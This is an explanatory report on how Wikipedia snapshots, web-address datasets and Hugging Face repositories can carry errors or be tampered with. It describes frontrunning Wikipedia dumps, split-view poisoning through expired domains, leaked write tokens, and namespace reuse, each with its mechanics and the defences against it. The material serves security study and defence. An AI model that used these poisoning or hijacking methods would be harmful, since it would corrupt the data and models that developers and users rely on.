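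The hoaxes in a snapshot of Wikipedia are also mostly the convincing ones. Suppose that each year 90 hoaxes appear that last an hour each, and one appears that lasts a year. The short-lived hoaxes are on the site for a total of 90 hours, and the long-lived one is there for 8,760. A snapshot taken at a random moment would contain, on average, one long-lived hoax and 0.01 short-lived ones. Wikipedia's quick removal of vandalism therefore helps its readers, but we can infer little from it about which errors a downloaded copy contains.

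One hoax, an article about an invented "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" status for five years before somebody exposed it in 2012. Among the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week, the median had only three views a day, although 24 had more than 10,000 views in total. Low readership limits the harm on Wikipedia itself but gives less protection in a retrieval system. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on how many people have read a passage, so an obscure hoax may be the closest match to an obscure question.

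People are also poor at recognising hoaxes by reading them. Kumar and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax, and told them not to look anything up. The volunteers picked the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to trust well-formatted articles. A classifier got 86%, partly because it also used the creator's editing history and counted how often other articles had mentioned the subject beforehand. Someone inspecting a downloaded file of titles and text is closer to the volunteers' position, since the file doesn't include the creator's history.

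The study could count only the hoaxes that editors eventually found, so it may have missed the longest-lived ones. It also covered only articles that were hoaxes as a whole, because Wikipedia has no label for a single false fact in an otherwise correct article. An invented sentence in a long article about a real town is probably harder to notice than an entire article about an invented town.

Good formatting has become a weaker sign of honest work since 2016, because a language model can write a long, tidy article with references in seconds. In August 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators delete machine-written pages without the usual discussion if they show signs that nobody reviewed them, such as references to works that don't exist. Someone who checks the references before posting would avoid leaving that sign.

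People also post machine-written text on forums. Stack Overflow, the largest Stack Exchange site, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022 because many looked good but were wrong. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 machine-written comments over several months in a Reddit forum for debating opinions. The forum's moderators found out in 2025 because the researchers told them.

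### Citations that have gone bad

*The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses retraction notices to measure how long English Wikipedia keeps citing retracted papers. Journals publish these notices when they withdraw a paper, which gives researchers a date to measure from. Ordinary factual errors rarely have such a date.

The study matched a database of retractions with a record of the papers that Wikipedia links to. It found 1,181 citations of 833 retracted papers in 900 articles and traced them through 824,079 revisions. In 336 cases, the article mentioned the retraction from the start. The other 845 citations were problematic. Editors had added 608 of them before the journal retracted the paper, and 237 afterwards with no warning in the text.

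By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 and added a warning to the text for another 103. The remaining 278, or 32.9%, were still uncorrected.

To measure the delay, Shi and colleagues started the clock once a paper was both retracted and cited in the article. They left out 83 citations that editors had corrected before the retraction. The median time to correction was 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years, an estimate that allows for the citations still waiting at the end. The delay varied by subject:

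| Field | Median time to correction |
|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 228 days |
| Social sciences | 724 days |
| Health sciences | 1,846 days |
| Life sciences | 2,720 days |

The gap between four minutes and 3.7 years reflects how much work it takes to notice the fault. Anyone can see that an insult doesn't belong in an article about a chemist. To notice a retraction, an editor has to look up the source again, possibly years after someone else cited it. Shi and colleagues also found that corrections came more slowly for papers with more academic citations, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

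A sentence that cites a retracted paper may still be true. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism or authorship disputes, and only about half of the retractions in the study were for fraud or error. The figures therefore measure how long a retraction goes without a visible response, not how long false sentences last.

The researchers also used a strict definition of correction. A program called RetractionBot flags withdrawn papers, mainly in an article's list of references. The researchers didn't count these flags as corrections because many readers never look there, though they found that flagged citations tended to get a proper correction sooner. The strict definition suits retrieval systems well because both wikimedia/wikipedia and FineWiki drop the references, so a warning that appears only there never reaches the language model.

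### Editions with few editors, and an edited copy

These studies of hoaxes and retractions cover English Wikipedia, which has far more editors than most other editions. In a small edition, a few people can control what the articles contain. Shi and colleagues cite work by Kharazian and others showing that such control has let misinformation persist. Kharazian and others studied Croatian Wikipedia, where a small group of administrators pushed a nationalist line for years.

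Other small editions have almost nobody to check the text. In 2025 Kenneth Wehr, the main administrator of Greenlandic Wikipedia, asked Wikimedia to close it because people who didn't speak the language had filled it with machine translations, many of them full of errors. Developers who work with small languages have few other sources, and those who don't read the language can't check the text themselves.

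Someone who wants to change Wikipedia's text without arguing with its editors can also copy the whole encyclopedia and edit the copy, known as a fork. Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia's Russian chapter, launched a fork called Ruwiki in June 2023. Its editors adapt articles from Russian Wikipedia to comply with Russian law.

*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compared about 1.9 million articles in Ruwiki, the fork, with the Wikipedia originals. Of these, 97.33% were exact copies of a Wikipedia version and 0.92% were unavailable. Ruwiki's editors had changed the other 33,664, or 1.75%, though in nearly half of those they had changed only formatting, references or labels. The editors had chosen prominent articles, which accounted for about 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views. They had changed 77.5%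 of the articles connected with both Ukraine and Russia.

The researchers used a language model to summarise the changes and then grouped the summaries, so the group sizes are approximate. About 24% of the changes they classified reassigned territory, for instance by replacing "Donetsk Oblast" with "Donetsk People's Republic". Another 11% altered the terms for the war, and 8% concerned sanctions.

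A spot check could easily miss all of this. Ruwiki's editors had changed the text itself in 0.96% of articles, so somebody who opened 100 articles at random would have a 0.9904¹⁰⁰, or 38%, chance of finding none of them. But users' questions aren't random, and a user who asks who governs Donetsk is much more likely to get an altered passage. Wikipedia's patrollers can't fix these passages because they have no power over the copy. Medeyko has announced plans to train language models on Ruwiki's text, according to Trokhymovych and colleagues.

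People can also influence an encyclopedia by supplying its sources. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In 2025 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, working with the Finnish company CheckFirst, reported that Wikipedia articles in dozens of languages linked to the network's sites. A link doesn't establish who added it or why. An editor may have found a site through a search engine and cited it in good faith, but the effect on a corpus can be the same as if the link had been added to spread propaganda.

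### The case for Wikipedia

Wikipedia's record over two decades is much better than these cases might suggest. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite research by Steinsson that describes how Wikipedia went from a questionable source in its early years to an increasingly reliable one, and work by Greenstein and Zhu that found its articles no more biased than those of an expert-written encyclopedia. The same paper reports an interview study in which experienced editors of English Wikipedia described disruptive editing of articles about the war in Ukraine. The study found no evidence of a state-sponsored operation on English Wikipedia. Ruwiki's editors made their changes on a separate site, which suggests that Wikipedia's community is an obstacle to making such changes on Wikipedia.

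Sourcing has also improved. Shi and colleagues cite a long-term study by Baigutanova and others that found growing use of peer-reviewed research. Since early 2026, every Wikipedia has prompted newcomers to add a citation before they publish new content, according to Wikipedia's Tech News (2026). The prompt should reduce unsupported claims, but a cited source can still be unreliable, as with the 237 retracted papers that editors added without a warning.

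Wikipedia also keeps a public history of nearly every change, whereas the owner of an ordinary website can rewrite a page and leave no public record of the old text. Wikimedia publishes the old versions in bulk. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset for studying how editors regulate Wikipedia, uses French Wikipedia's export of 1 April 2026, which contains the full text of every revision in 165 compressed files. The dataset excludes the few revisions whose text or author Wikipedia had suppressed.

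Anyone with this export can find reverts automatically. *WPTokens* compares the cryptographic hash of each revision with those of the 15 before it. A match means that an editor restored an earlier version and rejected the revisions in between. *WPTokens* then leaves the rejected revisions out of its comparison of texts, so reverted vandalism doesn't appear there. The method can't find an error that nobody reverted.

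Most people who download Wikipedia's text from a hub don't get this edit history, but they can find it with a revision number. Trokhymovych and colleagues could separate Ruwiki's changes from Wikipedia's own because the fork had kept the original revision numbers, which they used to find the last version the two sites shared. FineWiki and structured-wikipedia also keep these numbers, so a developer who finds a doubtful sentence in either one can open the exact revision it came from, see who added the sentence and check whether another editor has since removed it. With wikimedia/wikipedia, the developer would first have to search the article's history for the right version.

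## Can a dataset contain text that its source removed or its curator never saw?

If Wikimedia copies a Wikipedia article during the four minutes that a vandal's sentence is in it, the snapshot keeps the sentence after an editor removes it from the site, and so does every corpus built from the snapshot. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an attacker could cause this deliberately. They also studied datasets of web addresses, from which each user downloads the content separately. The curator may have checked every page, but users receive whatever is at those addresses when they download it.

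Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could alter a training set and studied the effects. Carlini and colleagues asked how the attacker would get the altered material in. The same question applies to retrieval corpora, because developers build many of them from the same snapshots.

### Editing just before the copy

Carlini and colleagues call the first method frontrunning. The attacker edits an article shortly before Wikimedia copies it into a snapshot, which keeps the edit even if Wikipedia's editors soon revert it. An edit made at a random time would seldom end up in a snapshot, because editors undo most vandalism quickly and the next snapshot could be two weeks away.

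In 2022, however, outsiders could predict roughly when Wikimedia would copy each article. Wikimedia started its English dumps on two fixed dates a month. Its software went through the articles in a fixed order, at a pace that changed little between dumps, and took nearly a day to finish. Tested on past dumps, the researchers' predictions were usually right to within about 30 minutes. The researchers could only narrow the actual time of each copy to a range. Allowing for this, they estimated that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copy on average. About 32% of the reverts in their data took longer than an hour.

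To measure reverts, the researchers collected the edits made from January 2021 to June 2022 and picked out those whose comments contained words that editors use when they undo something. They assumed that each had undone the edit immediately before it, which makes a revert look faster than it was if the editor had really removed something older. Planting bad edits and waiting would have been more accurate, but they considered that unethical and made no edits themselves.

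### What the 6.5% means

To estimate how often frontrunning would work, Carlini and colleagues calculated

A(*a*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1 − *pᵢ*)(1 − *lᵢ*)

*N* is the number of articles, and *a* shifts the edit earlier or later relative to the predicted copying time. *pᵢ* is the chance that somebody reverts the edit before Wikimedia copies article *i*. *lᵢ* is 1 if the edit comes too late for the copy and 0 otherwise.

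Suppose an attacker edits four articles. Two edits come in time, with 40% and 70% chances of being reverted early, and the other two come too late. An edit's average chance of success is then (0.6 + 0.3 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 22.5%. If the attacker edited earlier, fewer edits would come too late, but editors would have longer to revert all of them. The researchers tried a range of values for *a*, and the highest result was 6.5% for English Wikipedia.

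They present this figure as a lower bound because they didn't know exactly when Wikimedia copied each article, and they made two assumptions that lower the figure. They counted an edit as too late if it came after the earliest time the article might have been copied, and they counted a reversion as in time if it came before the latest.

The 6.5% is best understood as the average chance that one well-timed edit to one article gets into the dump. The authors acknowledge that limits on editing speed and IP bans would probably stop anyone who tried to alter 6.5% of the encyclopedia at once. They also admit they picked the best value of *a* with hindsight, though they think an attacker could estimate it from older dumps. But they assumed a single attempt per article, and someone who restored the text after each revert would have better odds. An edit that was harder to recognise as false than ordinary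 vandalism would presumably also be more likely to get in.

For other languages, they used Wiki-40B, a collection of Wikipedia text often used to train multilingual models. They could analyse 35 of its 39 non-English languages. Success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions were easier targets than English.

The researchers attribute the higher figures for small editions mainly to predictable copying times, rather than to having fewer people who revert edits. Wikimedia finishes copying a small edition sooner, and the edition changes less between dumps. A low figure doesn't show that an edition is safe. In some small editions, such as Slovak and Slovenian, people edit so rarely that the researchers could narrow the copying times only to wide ranges, which reduced the lower bound.

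Carlini and colleagues compare these rates with the 0.01% of a training set that earlier attacks had needed to alter. For a retrieval corpus, the overall percentage matters much less than the odds of altering particular articles, because an attacker who wants to change the answer to one question is targeting only one or a few.

The attacker also has to get the edit into the right dump. The text in wikimedia/wikipedia comes from the dump of 1 November 2023, so later edits can't affect it. An outsider usually can't know which month's dump a publisher will choose for a popular dataset. Some software reduces this obstacle, such as NVIDIA's Curator, a tool for preparing text that downloads the latest Wikipedia dump unless the user specifies a date. A planted sentence would reach such users quickly, but if an editor removed it before the next dump, their next download wouldn't contain it, whereas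 a dataset that nobody updates would keep it.

### Copying in random order, or waiting a day

Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the way Wikimedia makes its dumps. The first is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't tell when a particular article's turn will come. They put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If Wikimedia spread the copying evenly over 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have a 2.5/24 chance of being there at the right moment. Random order would therefore protect about

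1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

of the articles.

That leaves about 10% exposed, compared with the 32% of reverts that take over an hour. An attacker who can edit within an hour of the copy would have roughly a 32% chance of the edit being copied before it is reverted, so by this comparison random order would cut the risk by about two-thirds. The 6.5% that the attack achieved without any defence is less comparable, because it assumed the worst for the attacker at each step and the 10% didn't.

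The average also obscures the long-lasting edits, which matter most. An edit that lasts for the whole 24 hours gets into the dump whatever the order, and about 10% of the reverted edits in the study lasted longer than a day. The estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't use several accounts to keep restoring the text.

The second proposal is for Wikimedia to make a provisional copy, wait a day, apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, and only then release it. Of the edits in the study's data that were eventually reverted, editors had undone 50% after five minutes and 90% after a day. Waiting would help even if an attacker guessed the copying time exactly. Only corrections from trusted editors would be applied, because an attacker could otherwise use the extra day to remove accurate text from the copy.

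A newer count makes a one-day wait look less effective. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, the Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) counted about 467 million reverted edits across all Wikimedia sites up to March 2026. The table shows what share of them were reverted within each period.

| Time until the revert | English Wikipedia, 2021–2022 (Carlini and colleagues) | All Wikimedia sites, all years (xcollazo) |
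|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 50% | Not given |
| Up to 1 hour | About 68% | Not given |
| Up to 1 day | 90% | Not given |
| Up to 2 days | Not given | 55% |
| Up to 7 days | Not given | 62% |
| Up to 30 days | Not given | 70% |
| Up to 1 year | Not given | 87% |

The two counts define a revert differently. Carlini and colleagues looked for edits described as reverts in their comments, and assumed each had undone the edit just before it. xcollazo looked for edits that exactly restored an earlier text, as *WPTokens* does, and counted them even if years had passed. Many of the undone edits in xcollazo's count can't have been vandalism. The 30 sites with the highest shares of late reverts are all editions of Wiktionary, Wikimedia's dictionary. On the Estonian edition, 99.3% of about 358,500 reverted edits were undone in a later month, which looks more like routine maintenance by bots than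 cleanup after vandalism. The share of real vandalism that survives a day is therefore probably much lower than in the newer count, but it may well be higher than in the older one.

Removed text can also easily get into a snapshot by accident. In the newer count, about 35% of the reverts came in a later calendar month than the edit, so a copy made at the start of each month would have included many of those edits. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a dataset on this scale, so accidents have probably put far more removed text into snapshots than attackers have.

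Both proposals depend on editors who notice bad text and remove it. They offer less protection for articles that few people watch, and almost none against changes too subtle for a reader to question. They are even harder to apply to Common Crawl, a regularly updated copy of a large part of the web, because nobody reviews changes to the web as a whole. For such collections, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting content only if it appears on many separate sites. An attacker would then need to control more sites, but the test would also reject true statements that only one site had published.

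### What Wikimedia changed afterwards

Before publishing, the researchers told Wikimedia about the weakness, and researchers there acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since built a new export system, MediaWiki Content File Exports, but its stated reasons are different. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* lists the aims as guaranteeing levels of service and retiring the old export. An earlier plan there mentions lower maintenance and the "right to fork", the freedom that Ruwiki's founder used.

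The export dates are still predictable. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, the developers deliberately kept the old schedule, with exports on the 1st of the month and a smaller one in the middle. In January 2026, Wikimedia decided to drop the mid-month run for both the old and new systems (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). It made the change before announcing it, and one user complained that this had broken his workflows. NVIDIA still tells readers of its Curator guide to expect new dumps around the 1st and the 20th.

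With one dump a month instead of two, an attacker has half as many opportunities, but a bad edit that gets into a dump stays in the newest available copy for a month rather than about two weeks.

It is less clear whether an outsider can still predict the cut-off for a particular article. The new system exports a table of revisions that, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, receives new edits every hour and is checked daily. An early test version, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement an Airflow job that runs and publishes the XML dumps*, required the operator to enter a "publish until" date. If the released version works the same way, every article has the same cut-off, and an attacker no longer has to estimate when Wikimedia will reach each one. That would make the exports more predictable than the old dumps. Randomizing the order of the articles would not help, because their order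 would not affect which edits were included.

Wikimedia's public task records don't show whether the released version kept that setting. They include the schedule and the running times, such as about 26 hours for the full history of English Wikipedia, but nothing about a random order or a waiting period. It is unknown whether Wikimedia ever adopted either defence.

The old system hasn't disappeared either. Wikimedia's download page describes the old XML dumps as deprecated and recommends the new exports. But a developer said in the Wikimedia Phabricator discussion of the January decision that this applied to only two kinds of file, and that Wikimedia had no plan to stop producing "pages-articles", the old system's file of articles and some other pages. It also isn't clear whether the software still goes through them in the old order.

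The new design should at least make it easier to add a delay. Because the table contains past revisions, a program could wait a few days, check which exported revisions editors had since reverted, and replace those with the versions that preceded them. xcollazo was also working on a table that marks reverted edits, although the notes don't connect it with the exports.

The publisher of a dataset that keeps revision numbers, such as FineWiki or structured-wikipedia, could also look up those revisions a month later and withdraw the ones that editors had rejected, without waiting for Wikimedia.

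### Lists of addresses

Some datasets are too large to host, or contain material that their makers can't legally republish. The makers instead publish a list of web addresses, often with captions, and users run a program to download the content. LAION-400M, a dataset for training image models, lists about 408 million image addresses with captions.

Carlini and colleagues call the second attack split-view poisoning because the curator and the user see different content at the same address. The easiest way to carry it out is to buy expired domains. The owner of a web domain such as example.com pays a regular fee to keep it, and if the payments stop, anyone else can register the name and put new content at the old addresses. Timing doesn't matter because the new owner, while paying the fee, controls what every later user downloads from those addresses.

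At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,800 images, for at most $60 a year. The table covers some of the datasets in the study, and the figures in its last column are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
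| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but a new dataset can be exposed too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000 to buy. The dataset had taken nearly a year to collect, and some domains had expired during that time.

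To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. The domains returned only an error message, so nobody received altered content. The researchers' server got about 15 million requests a month, some from web crawlers and other visitors unrelated to the datasets. To exclude these, the researchers counted a download only if one internet address had requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, and those images made up at least half of that address's requests there. By this strict rule, they saw more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

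They also tested whether so few images could affect a model. For each target, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. In one test, the model gave the target image the wrong label they had chosen in 60% of cases. In another, a safety filter flagged more than 90% of the chosen harmless images as unsafe.

The researchers looked for signs that somebody had already done this. In CC3M, they found one domain whose new owner had replaced every image, but the owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, although they inspected only a sample of the millions of domains with changed images.

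This attack poses much less of a threat to text retrieval than to image models. The Wikipedia copies on Hugging Face contain the articles themselves, so nobody can change them by buying a domain. Of the datasets in the study, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC contain the most text, but users have to fetch only the pictures from the original sites. The study includes no corpus that distributes its text purely as addresses, but it covers only a selection of datasets up to 2023, so it can't show that none exist. For example, researchers have shared collections of tweets as lists of ID numbers because Twitter's terms restricted republishing the text.

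Developers can also create the problem for themselves. Suppose a company's assistant downloads 500 web pages from a list every night and rebuilds its index from them. An employee may have read every page when compiling the list, but if one of the domains expires and somebody else buys it, the assistant will index the new owner's text the following night.

### What a hash list costs

Cryptographic hashes can prevent split-view poisoning. The curator computes a hash of each item when collecting it and publishes the hashes with the addresses. The user's program then computes the hash of each item it downloads and discards any that doesn't match the published hash.

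After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added such hashes, including CC3M and LAION-400M. But a published hash protects only the users who check it. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of faces, already had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them. For the larger datasets, a single program, img2dataset, accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. They added an optional hash check to img2dataset, which can now protect most of the people who download these lists if they turn it on.

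However, a hash check also rejects harmless changes. The researchers compared an original 2018 copy of CC3M with a new download from 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those still matched their hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, for example because a website had resized or recompressed its pictures. A user who required matching hashes would have lost 62% of the images still online to keep out a few that might be malicious.

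A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more images than an exact hash. But an attacker can design an altered image to have the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider it a real defence. Exact hashes would be just as strict with text. A web page that displays today's date will have a different hash tomorrow, even if its article is the same. A curator could hash only the article's text, but then every user's program would have to extract that text in exactly the same way.

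Hashes don't help against frontrunning, because the snapshot already contains the bad edit when Wikimedia computes the hash. They also depend on an honest publisher who gives everyone the same list, a problem that digital signatures and public logs are meant to address.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy weren't convinced that it had exposed a new weakness, because the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The authors replied that every large dataset released in the past decade lacked these checks, and that three more had appeared without hashes since they first made the paper public. The reviewers are right that the remedy was well known, but the CC3M figures suggest that many dataset makers wouldn't have insisted on it even if they had thought of it. According to the authors, LAION-400M's maintainers made their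 hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

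## Who can change or replace a repository on a hub?

A repository's owner, anyone the owner has given write access, and anyone who has stolen the credentials of either can change its files after a developer has inspected and chosen it. In some cases, a stranger can also take over the repository's name. Developers who download from a hub therefore face a risk similar to that of an expired domain, whose buyer controls what later visitors download from its addresses.

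An organisation that owns repositories on Hugging Face gives each member one of four roles, which Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* sets out:

| Role | What the member can do |
|---|---|
| Read | Open the organisation's repositories |
| Contributor | Create repositories, and change only those |
| Write | Create repositories, and change, rename or delete any repository in the organisation |
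| Admin | Do all of this and manage the other members |

A member with the write role in an organisation can change everything the organisation publishes. At sentence-transformers, that would include all-MiniLM-L6-v2, two other models among the most downloaded for embedding, and the MS MARCO training sets. Hugging Face's description of the role doesn't mention any requirement for a second member to approve changes. An organisation can narrow this access by grouping its repositories and giving members a separate role in each group, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups*.

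### Leaked tokens

Programs usually log in to the hub with an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types. A read token lets a program download anything the token's owner can see, and a write token also lets it change anything the owner can change. A fine-grained token applies only to the repositories its owner chooses.

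If a member with the write role creates a write token, anyone who steals it can alter every repository in the organisation. Organisations accept these broad tokens by default, and only administrators on the paid Team and Enterprise plans can require fine-grained tokens instead, according to Hugging Face.

Developers leak tokens by leaving them in code they publish. In late 2023 the security company Lasso Security searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face and reported finding more than 1,600 working tokens. Of these, 655 had write permission, and some gave the researchers full access to the accounts that publish well-known language models, including Meta's Llama 2 and BigScience's BLOOM.

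Hugging Face now offers several ways to limit the damage from leaked tokens. Anyone who finds another person's token can submit it to a public address, and Hugging Face cancels it immediately. Automated build systems can prove their identity and receive a token that soon expires, so they have no permanent one to leak. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) announced ready-made sets of permissions, which make it quicker to create a token with limited access.

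But developers can still choose broad, permanent tokens, and cancelling a stolen token doesn't undo what the thief has already uploaded. *Hugging Face user access token*, a page from GitGuardian, which sells leak-scanning software, gives a rate of 114 Hugging Face tokens per million commits. The figure is undated and doesn't separate write tokens from read tokens, so it can't show whether the newer measures have helped.

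### Files from outsiders and bots

People without write access can propose changes through pull requests. When Hugging Face launched this feature, it suggested in *Introducing Pull Requests and Discussions* that users might supply weights for TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework.

Hugging Face stores proposed files on a separate branch of the repository that the contributor wants to change. According to Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions*, people who copy the repository don't get these branches by default but can request them. For example, in December 2023 a user called TDK2434 added a version of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in ONNX, a format that many programs can run, in pull request 40. That version's address begins with sentence-transformers' name, but the branch's history doesn't show whether anyone there accepted it. A developer who copies a commit identifier from a tutorial should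 therefore check that the commit belongs to the main branch.

Hugging Face also runs a bot that converts weights from PyTorch's older file format to safetensors, which is safer to load, and submits the result as a pull request. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer described how a malicious model could take over the conversion service and steal the bot's token. The attacker could then have sent pull requests to other repositories in the bot's name. The owners would still have had to accept them, but an owner is likely to trust a routine request from Hugging Face's bot more than one from a stranger.

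### One name, several sets of weights

all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has acquired most of its weight files through such contributions. The next table combines the commit history of sentence-transformers' repository with its file list from May 2025.

| Weights | Size | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 90.9 MB | August 2021, from nreimers, the original uploader |
| TensorFlow | 91 MB | June 2022, from joaogante, a Hugging Face employee |
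| Rust | 90.9 MB | November 2022, from guillaume-be, through a pull request |
| safetensors | 90.9 MB | About May 2024, through a pull request |
| ONNX and OpenVINO | Several files | Latest additions in about late 2024 |

The title of the safetensors pull request matches the standard title that Hugging Face's bot uses, though the file list doesn't name the contributor.

A Python program and a Rust program that both request sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2 can therefore get their weights from different people. If the conversions are correct, the two programs produce nearly the same vectors. Some of the ONNX and OpenVINO files store the weights as 8-bit integers to save memory and time, so their vectors differ slightly from the original's even when the conversion is correct. Comparing cryptographic hashes can't confirm that files in two formats contain the same model, because the hashes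 differ even when the model is the same.

If someone tampered with only the Rust file, Python users would be unaffected and wouldn't notice a problem. A company that tests the PyTorch weights but deploys the ONNX version hasn't tested the file its customers use.

A maintainer can check a converted file by running the same texts through both versions and comparing the vectors. This would catch mistakes and crude tampering but could miss a backdoor. If the format keeps the full numbers, the maintainer can also compare the weights one by one, which would reveal any change. The 8-bit files don't allow this comparison, but the maintainer could repeat the conversion with the same software and settings and compare the results.

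In the newest commit on one sentence-transformers pull request, a user called michaelfeil proposes changing a 53-byte configuration file that sets how much text the model accepts. Another configuration file controls pooling. Editing either file could change the model's output without changing the hash of the 91-megabyte weights file.

### What a program gets when it asks only for a name

A program usually identifies a model by its owner and name. If the program doesn't specify a revision, Hugging Face's software looks up the newest commit on the main branch and downloads that commit's files, unless the computer already has them. Two servers set up on different days can therefore run different versions of a model, even if their code is identical.

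A repository's owner can make a branch such as "main" or a tag such as "v1.0.0" point to another commit, so requesting either one may return different files later. A full commit identifier always refers to the same files because git, the version-control software, computes it from their contents. Specifying this identifier is called pinning.

*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) covers the general problem as a code smell called "No Model Version Pinning". A code smell is a habit that doesn't stop a program from working but tends to cause trouble later. Without a pinned version, a model's behaviour can change without notice, and developers can't tell which version produced an earlier result.

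Even without an attacker, a model update can cause an additional problem for retrieval systems, because their indexes contain vectors from the version that embedded the passages. Suppose a company indexes its passages in March and moves to a new server in June, after the model's owner has uploaded retrained weights. The new server embeds users' questions with the new weights and compares them with vectors made by the old ones. If both versions produce vectors of the same length, the system reports no error, but it may return the wrong passages.

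Hinds and Kammel, in *Silent Injection*, measured how often developers pin their downloads. Among the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub, they found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's Transformers library. Their scanner searched the source code, without running it, for commands that download models, tokenizers, datasets or individual files. It counted a download as unsafe if the code gave no revision or only a branch or tag.

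The study classified 1,618 repositories (97.0%) as unsafe, 48 as partially safe and 2 as safe. The unsafe and partially safe repositories together make up 99.9% of the total. Neither share exactly matches the study's headline figure of 99% misconfigured, but pinning is clearly very rare. The scanner flagged 15,320 files, or about nine per repository.

The study doesn't show how many working systems an attacker could reach. An unpinned download is harmless until somebody uploads a bad version, and scanning code doesn't show whether a command belongs to a widely used product or an old tutorial. A company may also use the published code but load the model from its own server. But the sample came from popular projects, and there is little reason to expect developers of obscure ones to be more careful.

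Hinds and Kammel contributed a rule to Bandit, a free scanner for Python code, that warns developers about unpinned downloads. Developers can pin a download by adding one setting to their code. The main disadvantage is that they no longer get improvements automatically. This matters little for an embedding model, because they would have to recompute the index before using a new version anyway. It matters more for a corpus, since a fixed copy of Wikipedia keeps the errors that a later commit would correct.

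### Abandoned names

Even an honest owner can expose users by deleting an account. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, the name becomes available again. A stranger can register it and create a repository with the old repository's name. Programs that load the model by name then download the stranger's files. Unit 42 calls this model namespace reuse.

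If the owner deletes the account, programs that use its models start to fail, which gives developers a chance to notice. There may be no warning if the owner first transferred the models to another account. For example, after one company takes over another, it may move the acquired company's models to its own account and delete the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working. But if a stranger registers the old account name and creates a repository with the same name as the original, the redirect stops and the requests go to the stranger's repository.

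The redirect from a repository's old name ends when the name is reused, because an owner who reuses a name expects the link to lead to the new repository. In *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, patrickramos had renamed a repository and created a new one under the original name, but the old link still led to the renamed repository. A reply blamed the browser's stored data and said that Hugging Face had also released a fix. Hugging Face's rule also applies to strangers, so if a stranger reuses the name, the old link leads to the stranger's repository.

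Unit 42 tested the attack on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy selected Hugging Face models and marks those Google has verified. The researchers found verified models whose authors no longer had accounts. They registered one of the old account names, uploaded their own model in place of the missing one and deployed it through Vertex AI. Their model gave them access to the container that ran it, an isolated environment with limited permissions. They did the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and gained the permissions of the Azure endpoint, the service running the model. After each test, they removed the malicious code from their repository.

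They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could register. Kaggle's model catalogue included several vulnerable models from Hugging Face, so a developer could be at risk without using Hugging Face directly.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks deployment of those models on Vertex AI. This removes most of the risk there, but if the scan checks only whether an account exists, it could miss a deleted name that someone registers again before the next scan. SecurityWeek reports that Unit 42 also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but mentions no fix by either company. Unit 42 considers the underlying problem unsolved.

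Hugging Face could retire the names of widely used repositories, as GitHub does. People with a legitimate claim to an abandoned name would then need another way to get it, but that inconvenience seems small compared with the risk.

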